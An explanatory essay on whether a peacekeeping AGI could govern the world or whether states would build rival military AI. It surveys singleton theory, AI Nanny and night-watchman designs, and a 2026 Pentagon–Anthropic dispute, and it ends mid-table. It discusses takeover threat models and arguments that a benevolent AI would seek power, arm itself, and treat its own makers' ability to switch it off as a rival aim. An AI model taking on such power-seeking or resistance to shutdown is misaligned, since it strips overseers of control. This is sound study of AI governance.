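# Could a benevolent AGI govern the world, or would militaries keep separate AI systems with their own objectives?

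## The claim and its three parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. No AGI has held political authority, but writers on AI have discussed for some twenty years what might happen if one did. One hope is that an AGI that its makers assign to keep the peace could have authority over states and stop them from fighting, much as a national government does with its provinces.

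A sceptical answer to that hope has three parts. First, a peacekeeping AGI could not become the sole controller of world affairs. Second, states would build military AI to serve their own ends anyway. Third, the resulting division between rival powers, each with capable systems, would affect how well states coordinate and how stable the peace between them is.

The claim combines three separate questions. The first is whether it is possible for an AGI to hold global control, the second is whether governments would choose to build rival systems, and the third is what consequences that division would have. Evidence on one question often doesn't help answer the others.

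### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI at the level of the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it already exists. The exact definition has limited bearing on the question of world government, because a system could meet any of them and still have no authority over anyone.

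Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a collection of expert views, instead defines it as AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own purposes outside their control. If the term meant that, no superintelligence could be loyal to a state, and part of the sceptic's case would be false by definition. It is better to define superintelligence by capability alone and leave open who, if anyone, controls it.

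The objective of a system is what its makers train or instruct it to bring about. A peace-oriented AGI aims to prevent or end violent conflict, whichever side is involved. A state-loyal system aims to secure the advantage of one particular state. Suppose two neighbouring states are fighting over a river valley. The peace-oriented AGI favours a ceasefire that will hold, perhaps even one that leaves the valley with the wrong side. The state-loyal system may also favour a ceasefire, but only two weeks later, after its own army has captured a bridge. Its operators can forbid it to fire weapons, but its objective stays the same. Military AI is a wider category than either of these. It covers everything armed forces use AI for, from planning and intelligence analysis to target selection and autonomous weapons, and much of it falls well short of AGI.

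### A single controller need not be a machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton", the usual term for a world under one controller. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

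A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify as a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler, such as a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents follow the code and monitoring works well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code can spread until it governs everyone. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, for instance by halting an arms race that no participant can safely quit on its own.

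A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice day to day, because it enforced only a few background conditions such as basic security. Separate military AIs are therefore not enough to make the sceptic's case. If every army kept its own AI for logistics and intelligence, but something above them reliably prevented war, the world would still be a singleton. The definition rules out only a system strong enough to threaten the agency at the top.

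The opposite condition is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers, or several AI systems serving them, are comparably strong. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes one way this could happen: progress stalls, perhaps because of treaties, before any AI agent gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals). A later shift in power could still produce a singleton. Bostrom thinks some kind of singleton is more likely than not to emerge eventually, and points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and multinational bodies. This extrapolation has no date, so it is compatible with centuries of division. A claim that an AGI "could not" take control therefore needs to specify a period.

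"Could not" is also a strong phrase because it means that a single AI ruler is impossible. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reviews the arguments that one AI system would dominate and tries to show that none of them makes this certain. For example, a system might not seek power over the world even if power would serve its goals. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that no military strategy is unbeatable and that a real military AGI would probably have blind spots for determined adversaries to exploit, especially when first deployed. These are decent reasons to doubt that a single AI ruler is inevitable, but they do not come close to showing that one is impossible.

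The idea of a single AGI governing the world may seem natural partly because of habit. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) observes that benchmarks score single models and that forecasters predict when "the" first AGI will arrive, as if history would end with the arrival of one actor. That doesn't settle whether the idea is right.

### How the parts come apart

States might agree not to build AGIs of their own, even if no AGI ever gains control of the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the case for racing assumes a rival who is already racing or likely to start, and that without such a rival there is no urgent need to race. A moratorium on superintelligence would still allow narrower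 military AI, so the prediction that states will keep separate AI systems would fail only for the most advanced systems.

Even if states build loyal systems, a single controller of the permissive kind that Bostrom describes could still emerge above them. One of the loyal systems could also win outright. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place itself. If one state's system won, the sceptic would have been right that states would arm themselves and that no peace-oriented AGI would take control, but wrong that the division would last.

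The division might not matter very much, either. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent from attack, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, nuclear weapons might keep deterring great powers largely regardless of whose AI was better. The division would then affect many things, but not the largest wars. It is also possible that rival systems would be very dangerous in a crisis, and that governments would never build them because they believed this.

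### Why states might arm anyway

Warnings often go unheeded in international politics, and the standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so they arm too. The classic account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), which contrasts the dilemma with ordinary life. A householder can put bars on the windows without making law-abiding neighbours less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened every state with coasts, trade or colonies to lose, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain in turn objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain.

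Jervis traces the problem to the lack of an international sovereign that could make states cooperate. Cooperating benefits a state if others also cooperate but may be disastrous if they do not. Even states that are all content with the status quo can end up worse off than they need be. Today's leaders cannot bind their successors, so a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful.

With AI, the dilemma could start before anyone has built a dangerous system. Rendall and colleagues think an intense arms race could break out merely because whoever reaches superintelligence first might be able to take over the world. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes a loop in which governments that treat AGI as a contest for survival create secrecy and distrust, which rule out cooperation and make the contest seem real. If so, the prediction that states will build rival systems is partly self-fulfilling, and what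 governments believe about each other can change the outcome.

The naval example also applies to the peace-oriented AGI. A system able to stop any war by force must be able to stop any army, so a government would see that it could be used to defeat its own. The designers' good intentions would reassure that government about as much as British intentions reassured the Germans. But the security dilemma exists because no authority stands above the states, and a working singleton would be such an authority. The dilemma is therefore mainly an obstacle to establishing a singleton, and we can infer much less from it about whether that order would last once it existed.

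### Hibbard's dilemma

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2015) calls the choice between one very powerful AI system and several "a real dilemma". A single system would have absolute power over humanity, so people would be greatly tempted to abuse it. The abuse he mostly has in mind is a small group of people using the system to rule everyone else. Several systems would interact so unpredictably that nobody could be confident they would help people rather than harm them.

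He adds that even if people decided one system was better, they might be unable to enforce that decision in a world of competing corporations and nations. If these institutions cannot negotiate a shared system, each may build one to represent its own interests, and those barely able to build one may cut corners on ethics to do it.

Hibbard also writes down what separates a shared system from a private one. His AI ranks possible outcomes with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it works out that number from the values of a set of people. In simplified notation, the shared version is

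U = (1/n) × Σ f(v(d))

where v(d) is the value that person d would put on the outcome, n is the number of people, and f is a function that makes gains to the least satisfied count for more. The sum runs over all of humanity. The private version is

U = Σ c(d) × v(d)

where the weights c(d) add up to one but need not be equal, and the sum may cover only the system's owners. The weights might follow shareholdings, or they might all fall on one person.

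Hibbard's examples are shareholders and a sole owner, but the second formula also fits a state-loyal system if the sum runs over the citizens of one state, or over its leaders. Foreigners then have no weight except where the people the system serves care about them, though the formula doesn't make the system hostile to them. A peace-oriented AGI has a narrower objective than everyone's welfare, so it is not quite the shared version either, but it does count the dead on both sides. Much of the engineering could be the same in all these systems. If so, a government able to build one kind would need little more than a different set of weights to build another.

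Hibbard thinks systems that serve different people might still come to cooperate. They may calculate that competing endangers those people, then share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function, roughly as humans do in politics and trade. The result would be something like a singleton, formed by agreement among systems that began separately. Hibbard does not say how likely this is, and he relies on reasoning, without cases or data. His argument supports the prediction that states may each build their own systems. It gives less support to the claim that a single controller is impossible, because he argues only that one would be dangerous and hard to bring about.

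### What counts as evidence

No AGI has held office, so nobody can test the claim directly. Theories of international politics are the most developed substitute, but scholars developed them for states run by humans. Rendall and colleagues say that research on AI and war has concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which is restricted to particular domains.

It is uncertain how far earlier attempts to bring dangerous technologies under common control apply to AGI. In the views that The Millennium Project collected, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations' crime and justice research institute says that many treaties offer lessons but none can be copied directly. Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat gives one reason: nuclear technology needs rare materials and specialised equipment, while researchers share AI methods openly and many kinds of people can get the hardware.

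Experiments with language models in simulated crises observe real AI systems, but the systems' choices kill nobody and bind no government. The military AI now in use shows what states choose to build at today's level of capability. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and frequently off target, so even that level is hard to determine. Surveys and interviews record what people expect or would accept, not what will happen, and the way they are conducted can make them weaker evidence still. The Millennium Project drew up 22 questions for 55 experts and thought leaders, let them answer only those they preferred, and took some of the views from statements already online. Such a collection can show how widely informed people disagree about governing AGI, but not how many of them hold each view.

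## Designs for an AGI that keeps the peace

Several people have sketched an AI system that would stop humans from destroying one another. The sketches differ on how intelligent it should be, what it may do to a government that resists, and who could switch it off. None is an engineering plan, but they are worth examining in detail because much of the difficulty only shows up once somebody writes down the system's duties.

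### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined an AGI somewhat smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would keep the world stable while humanity worked out how to approach the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans start to drive technological change. He worries mainly about small groups, because he argues that advancing technology lets a few people do more damage with less money and education, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He also does not expect governments to stop the technology, since China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity if the United States gave up AI and synthetic biology.

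The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots, along with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its preprogrammed goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking any technology that would threaten its ability to do so. Preventing war is not a listed goal, but the Nanny would presumably prevent wars because they cause involuntary deaths.

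The Nanny's makers would limit it mostly through built-in inhibitions. It should not modify its goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence, and it should avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then, almost nobody can change it. It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals, but it decides whether they are right. Goertzel raises the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and replies only "Oops."

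His academic paper on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. Governments would find a permanent Nanny harder to accept than one that steps down after 200 years, although even 200 years is far beyond any government's planning.

Writers disagree about whether a Nanny would be easier to build safely than a full superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think that a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts on human values. Goertzel thinks the hardest of those problems is keeping a system's goals fixed while it radically rebuilds itself, and the Nanny would not rebuild itself that way. This seems to answer only part of the objection, since a system can keep its goals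 and still have had the wrong ones from the start. *Narrow AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI instead. That might make the machine safer, but it would give power to whoever operates the surveillance, which risks the abuse that Hibbard feared from a single system.

### Yamakawa's three conditions

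In a 2019 proposal centred on peace between human societies, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit in Tokyo, set three conditions for an AI system that could keep that peace. The system must operate continuously and stably. It must have a way to intervene that maintains peace on the basis of a common value. And all of human society must be able to agree on some minimum value.

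Yamakawa used a thought experiment to examine only the condition of stable operation. A group of AI agents lands on a distant planet to make it habitable for humans. The agents have to be autonomous and spread out, because each must react quickly to its surroundings and accidents may destroy any of them. Each breaks the common goal into smaller goals that suit its location and body, and over time these smaller goals diverge. Agents find it easiest to trust others of similar design in similar circumstances, so they form groups, and the groups start competing for resources.

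The agents can't settle conflicts just by communicating, because messages arrive late or not at all, agents with different designs understand the same goal differently, and checking each agent's goals against all the others' takes a lot of computation. Yamakawa proposes a shared goal-management system. When two agents conflict, a third decides which sub-goal better serves the common goal, and both must comply. In an emergency, the system can suspend an agent or shut it down.

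If Yamakawa is right that a robust peacekeeper must consist of many agents, those agents would have to keep the peace among themselves before they could keep it among states. He thinks this is feasible, though many technical problems remain. But his argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agents never lie to or betray one another. He points out that human organisations can't confirm each other's intentions, which is one reason almost every nation has armed forces.

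Yamakawa leaves the other two conditions, which matter more for world government, largely open. The AI society would observe what people value, arbitrate their disputes, and persuade and educate them, but he does not say what it would do about a government that ignored its ruling. He suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as the minimum common value. He also leaves open who could change the system. He says human operators could help run early versions, but someone would then have to stop them from distorting the rulings. His later *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* starts from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, which leaves less hope of settling who may change the system.

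### The night watchman

The most specific design comes from the alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea, and Neyman applies the same duties to relations between countries.

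He imagines that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, that developers expect to reach it within a year or two, and that researchers have luckily worked out how to build AI that does what its makers intend. A leading power or a coalition then builds the watchman, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries. He therefore assumes that the technical problem that worries most writers on AI risk is solved, and asks what problems would remain.

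The watchman's first duty is to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or a large bioterrorist attack. It leaves one-off murders to ordinary police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. It must also prevent anyone from building comparably powerful systems that are not aligned to it, by blocking their training or auditing them closely. In return, it keeps improving itself so it can safely let everyone else have more capable AI.

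Neyman would also have the watchman stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, extorting concessions in negotiations, or making any regime permanent. A commenter on his post calls some of these duties poison pills, because most bargaining uses leverage and no major power would want a machine to decide which kinds are fair.

A consensus of the world's major powers could amend the watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman would not name those powers in the text, since the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years. For ambiguous cases, he suggests a court-like panel or instructing the watchman to simulate one. The watchman could also work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power.

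### Taiwan

Neyman himself raises Taiwan as a sticking point. He would prefer that China not invade, but he accepts that China might consent only if there were an explicit exception for Taiwan, which he would find sad but perhaps necessary.

Suppose first that the agreement has no exception. China then gives up the option of force for as long as the watchman lasts, unless every other major power agrees to an amendment. One commenter on the proposal observes that the possibility of war shapes negotiations even when nobody fights, so a ban on war changes what each side can negotiate. Taiwan would gain from the ban and China would lose, and China would know this before signing.

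If the agreement contains the exception, the watchman stands aside when Chinese troops land in Taiwan, but American ships may then arrive to help the island. If the exception covers only Chinese operations, the watchman may have to treat an American attack on the Chinese fleet as aggression and protect the invader. If it covers both sides, the watchman permits the war between China and the United States that it was mainly meant to prevent.

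Vague wording would not help for long. A commenter asks what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. No army would have crossed the strait, and Beijing would regard the officers as working in their own country. If Taiwanese police resisted with guns, someone would have to decide who started the violence, and a human panel might need weeks to do so. A bargain weighted by each side's power would be faster, but it would favour China because China is stronger, which is also why an invasion might succeed.

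Neyman thinks the major powers could settle such points, with AI helping them find compromises. His model is the US Constitution, whose drafters compromised over the slave trade because all the states wanted a union. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because the states fought a civil war over slavery about seventy years later.

A state that attacks its own citizens raises a similar problem. The watchman's duties include stopping genocide, but may not include stopping brutal repression below that level. The same commenter imagines a persecuted region that tries to secede. The watchman would have to decide whether to intervene, whether to let neighbours intervene, and whether to treat an army that enters to protect the region as an invader. Any rule for these cases takes a position on sovereignty that some government would reject, and even a system with no preference between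 the sides would need to decide which borders and governments to recognise.

### Stronger than every army

Even if everyone agreed on the rules, somebody would have to enforce them. To work out how much military strength this takes, let s be the peacekeeper's strength and m₁, m₂ and so on the strengths of the states. Treating strength as a single number is crude but enough here.

To stop any state acting alone, the peacekeeper must be stronger than the strongest state. To stop every possible alliance, it must be stronger than all the states combined. If three states have strengths of 10, 8 and 5, the peacekeeper needs a strength above 10 to stop any one of them and above 23 to stop all three together. A peacekeeper stronger than all the states combined could also conquer them.

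No peacekeeper is needed if the other states reliably help against an attacker. When the state of strength 10 attacks, the other two have a combined strength of 13 and can stop it themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on states in this way to enforce a ban on superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. The weakness is that the state of strength 8 may stay out of the fight or join the attacker.

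*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that a ban on superintelligence would need little enforcement, because no state would want to build it if it had even limited trust that other states weren't building it. A ban on invasion would probably need more enforcement, since a government may want its neighbour's territory even if the neighbour is peaceful.

A commenter on Neyman's proposal asks why keeping the peace requires a superintelligence. States could already promise to join in punishing any invader, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the commenter suspects they don't because they cannot agree on what to commit to. An AI might carry out such a commitment impartially, without using its surveillance for other ends as a human police force might. This helps only if governments can confirm it. Neyman wants them to inspect the training process closely enough to rule out a hidden backdoor,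 but admits that this may be too much to expect.

The most dangerous period may be before the peacekeeping AGI is strong enough to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It warns that some leaders might take preventive action against a rival whose AI was about to give it a monopoly on power. Those leaders could see an unfinished peacekeeping AGI in another country's data centre as much the same threat.

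### Why a benevolent AI might arm

The enforcement problem concerns force that designers deliberately give the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a benevolent AI with rivals would acquire military power even if nobody had planned it.

1. The AI has a goal that covers the whole Earth or has no end date. A benevolent AI qualifies, because it must be able to reach everyone in order to protect them.
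2. Such a goal conflicts with the aims of others. These include the AI's own makers, who can switch it off, as well as states, teams building other AIs, and any other AIs that already exist.
3. The AI therefore needs power over its actual and possible rivals, and the tools to win a struggle with them.
4. The rivals arm in response. Even an AI with no general aim of maximising anything must adopt military goals for a while or lose, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime.
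5. After a victory, new enemies remain possible, so the AI may never disarm and return to its original purpose.

They define militarisation as creating tools that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, together with a strategy for winning global dominance. This definition is broad enough to include hacking a rival laboratory or intimidating its researchers with late-night phone calls. Its breadth makes the conclusion easier to reach.

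Good intentions offer limited protection in their account. A young AI under time pressure might choose crude methods because they take less planning, and might calculate that some deaths now are worth a very good future. Two benevolent AIs could also become enemies. They might recognise each other and merge, or one might switch itself off, but either could suspect the other of lying about its goals. Showing source code would not remove the suspicion, because code can be faked. The two would then arm against each other while keeping a truce.

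The third step is the most doubtful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, let alone to a catastrophic degree. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A benevolent AGI would presumably have similar scruples.

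Turchin and Denkenberger have a second argument that avoids this objection. They claim that only systems that aim at global dominance will obtain it, so an AI with scruples about seeking dominance would lose. That may be true, but it is a prediction about who would win a contest for the world, and it doesn't show that a benevolent AI would arm itself. This distinction hardly matters to a sceptic about benevolent world government, because either way the world would not get a gentle ruler.

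Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the third step. He models an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and asks what we could predict about it without knowing its goals. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a peacekeeping AGI with authority over every state would be close to that case.

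Goertzel and Neyman both make suppressing rivals one of the system's duties, so the debate about hidden drives matters less for their designs. Goertzel argues that the worry about power-seeking applies to an AI competing with rough equals, whereas his Nanny would be far stronger than anyone. But the Nanny would have rough equals until it became that strong, so by his own reasoning the worry would apply until then.

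### Persuasion, mediation and defence

The argument fails at the first step if the AGI's goal is modest enough. A mediator that works on one border dispute at the invitation of both governments, and stops when either asks it to, does not need to defeat anyone. Neyman allows for a watchman that relies on diplomacy if countries refuse to give it the resources to use force, and Yamakawa's system would persuade and educate.

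A very good AGI mediator might prevent many wars. It could find compromises that human diplomats miss, and each side could tell it things in confidence that they would not tell the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also mentions "treaty bots", third-party systems that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties.

 

However, such bots would serve parties that had already agreed, and a mediator's peace also lasts only as long as the people who could fight consent to it. If one side expects to be much stronger in ten years, the other side may doubt any promise the first makes today, and good advice does not remove that doubt. The mediator avoids militarisation by giving up control. Turchin and Denkenberger accept something like this when they say an AI that does not aim for world domination would probably have relatively little effect on global events. That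 seems to underrate mediation, but a mediating AI would not govern the world.

Persuasion can also become coercion. If an AGI could change a president's mind at will, the president's army would offer no protection, and other governments would have reason to fear the system as a weapon. The AGI would have to present its arguments openly and accept refusal to remain a mediator.

Purely defensive means, such as missile shields or protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, look more promising. But a shield over one country lets that country attack others without fear of retaliation, so the AGI would have to protect everyone equally. Its power to withdraw a shield would also be a threat. Nor would shields stop a rival superintelligence, which the AGI would have to stop during training, on another country's territory.

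Destroying weapons without hurting anyone, as the watchman would, is humane, but the weapons' owner would not see it as defensive. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of using tiny robots to disable a country's nuclear missiles, which might look peaceful to outsiders but which that country would regard as an act of war. They add that an open project to build a world-controlling AI could provoke a preventive strike, which gives its leaders a reason to work in secret. Secrecy would remove the transparency that Neyman's plan depends on.

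### Disagreement about what is benevolent

People disagree about what a benevolent ruler would do, so an AGI that acted on one answer would be imposing it on everyone else. Goertzel's design would forbid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. This rules out some horrors but gives little protection to small nations. Taiwan has about 23 million people, roughly 0.3% of humanity, so even its unanimous opposition would not come near a majority. Yamakawa suggests using the Sustainable Development Goals, but governments can all endorse a broad list of aims and still disagree about which comes first when two of them conflict.

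Neyman responds by asking for less agreement. His watchman leaves the questions of how people should live and how to divide the universe to later generations with better advice. This is the best answer of the three, though the Taiwan case shows that even a narrow duty to keep the peace involves disputed judgements. One commenter, who independently had a similar idea called "Guardian AI", would narrow the duty further, to preventing rival superintelligences and self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses. Agreement on this should be easier to get, because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. The commenter finds the idea much harder to defend once it extends to general peacekeeping. A guardian that everybody could accept might therefore be one that doesn't stop ordinary wars.

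Another commenter questions whether a narrow system is possible, citing "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. If values spread through a system like this, a watchman would have many opinions beyond keeping the peace, and signatories could not count on its neutrality. The commenter suggests dividing the work among several systems that check one another, an option Neyman also lists. But these systems could conflict. In his version with an American and a Chinese watchman, Neyman asks what happens if the American system tries to protect Taiwan and the Chinese system tries to stop it.

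### A humble AGI might decline to rule

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that developers could design superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system takes seriously the chance that it is wrong, as a professor teaching Kant might admit that a student with far less training may have understood a passage better. A cautious system tries small steps and waits to see how others react. A multilateral system seeks the support of people and other AI systems before it acts, without manipulating them.

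One objection is to the idea that an agent should bring about whatever outcome it calculates to be best. If agents follow that idea and any one of them can cause an outcome alone, a single dissenter can impose it even when 99% of people think it is worse. An AGI that accepted this objection would be unlikely to seize world power, and might refuse it if offered.

One reply is that a humble multilateral AGI could still take the job if the major powers agreed on a limited mandate, because it would then have the support it was looking for. But it would face a conflict between caution and speed. Stopping an invasion may require action within hours, and the invaders may be among the governments whose approval it wants. A mandate could authorise action in advance, but only for cases its drafters had foreseen.

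An AGI could also be too humble to keep the peace. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI with a Daoist outlook that views people as a nature lover views wild animals, and so lets nature take its sometimes painful course. Such an AI would not intervene in wars. Jared Harris, a commenter, worries that this outlook could turn into managing humans invisibly, and Schwitzgebel is inclined to agree.

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that if one AI refuses to take over the world, another may do it soon after. Governments that wanted a humble AGI to stay out of power would therefore still need some way to stop a less humble one.

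## Why a state would want AI with its own objective

A government could welcome a peacekeeping AGI and still want its own AI system. Whether that system would undermine the peacekeeper depends on how it is separate, and "separate" can mean at least four things.

An AI system with a separate objective tries to bring about a different outcome from other systems. If it has separate permissions, its operator lets it do things that other users' copies may not, such as choose targets. Separate custody means that a state runs the system itself and nobody else can switch it off or alter it. Separate hardware, such as a chip inside a drone, lets the system react faster and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

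These four can vary independently. Suppose two rival armies each keep a copy of the same impartial AI in their own bunker. Custody and hardware are separate, but the copies share an objective, so they have no reason of their own to fight. Now suppose both armies rent the same model from one foreign company, and each instructs it to help its own side win. They share the hardware and the supplier, and only the objectives differ, but the model is working on both sides of a war. The sceptic's prediction is about the second case, but a count of national military AI projects would include the first as well.

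### What military work requires

A 2026 dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic involved all four. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and for AI contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the government's existing safeguards should be enough.

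That part of the dispute was about permissions. Armies need wider permissions than most civilian users, but a peace-oriented AGI could have them too. Neyman's night watchman, for example, would have permission to destroy an invader's weapons.

The Pentagon worried more about who controlled the AI. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Michael asked what would happen if the software went down or refused an instruction in the next fight. He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model", and he wanted several suppliers so that losing one would matter less.

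The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the department later argued in court that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it has no visibility into the model and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. If this is right, Anthropic couldn't shut the model down in mid-battle. But a supplier might still train something unwanted into the next version, and tests could miss it.

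In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable military AI, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule does not mention international bodies, but a peacekeeping AGI run by one would raise the same problem more severely, because it would be built to stop armies. A government that wants AI nobody else can disable would be unlikely to make its army depend on such a system.

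Separate hardware matters only for some jobs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal under which the military uses OpenAI's models over the cloud, while OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would require models on the devices themselves, which the deal excludes. Staff officers drafting a plan can wait a few seconds for a distant data centre to respond, but a drone whose link is jammed can't rely on one. The deal also suggests that in February the department was willing to accept less than full custody, although the June memorandum may leave less room for such terms.

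It is harder to tell how much armies need a separate objective. Michael complained on television that Anthropic had a "different policy preference" built into Claude through its constitution, the document setting out the values Anthropic trains into the model. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* called this confusing, because the military was still using Claude. Ma reports that the military kept using it during the war on Iran, in which AI was helping to identify potential targets. A model can evidently be useful to one side of a war even if its military customer dislikes its values.

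The government's stated goals for AI are better evidence. Its January strategy calls for "Military AI Dominance", and its June memorandum calls for a decisive and lasting AI advantage over all adversaries. Two rival states cannot both be dominant, so an impartial system could not pursue this goal for both. The memorandum also requires "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The White House therefore expects the government to choose the objectives. These are one government's statements, but other governments that feel threatened by an American advantage would have reason to want the same.

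A lot of military work doesn't need such an objective. An impartial AI could maintain trucks, translate intercepted messages or shoot down missiles aimed at a city. Planning how to defeat a particular neighbour does need one, because the system has to act as if it wanted one side to win.

### Defence without taking sides

A benevolent AGI could help any country defend itself against an unlawful attack, and many soldiers would say this is all they want from it. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, expects most nations to use AGI-controlled robots to protect themselves and their allies. The commenter thinks an AGI that helped an invader would not count as aligned, because it would contradict what most of humanity values.

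A benevolent AGI would take sides according to what states do. If state B fired missiles at state A, it would protect A, but if A shelled B a month later, it would protect B. It could not side with A unconditionally, even if A's taxpayers had paid for it.

A government that expected only to repel invasions would give up little by relying on this system. But after pushing invaders back over the border, A's generals may want to destroy the depots on the other side so that the invaders can't return. B will call that an invasion. The AI then has to decide whether A's war is still defensive, so A loses the final say on a question that governments usually answer in their own favour. A would also have to share its war plans with a system that might later defend B.

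The post's writer replies to the commenter that even an aligned AI would be aligned with only some human values, because no existing institution could combine everyone's. The writer adds that an AGI's owner might be able to oppress people without robots. By analogy, if a modern state landed in the Bronze Age, its neighbours would probably be speaking its language within two decades. Conditional defence doesn't address this worry, because it protects borders but doesn't reduce the owner's other advantages.

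### A choice between two states

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows the incentive to switch. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, such as an oil field. If both rely on an impartial AI to settle the dispute, each gets 50. If one switches to a state-loyal system, it gets 70, the other gets 25, and the struggle wastes 5. If both switch, each gets 40 and the struggle wastes 20.

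| | B keeps the impartial AI | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the impartial AI | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 70 |
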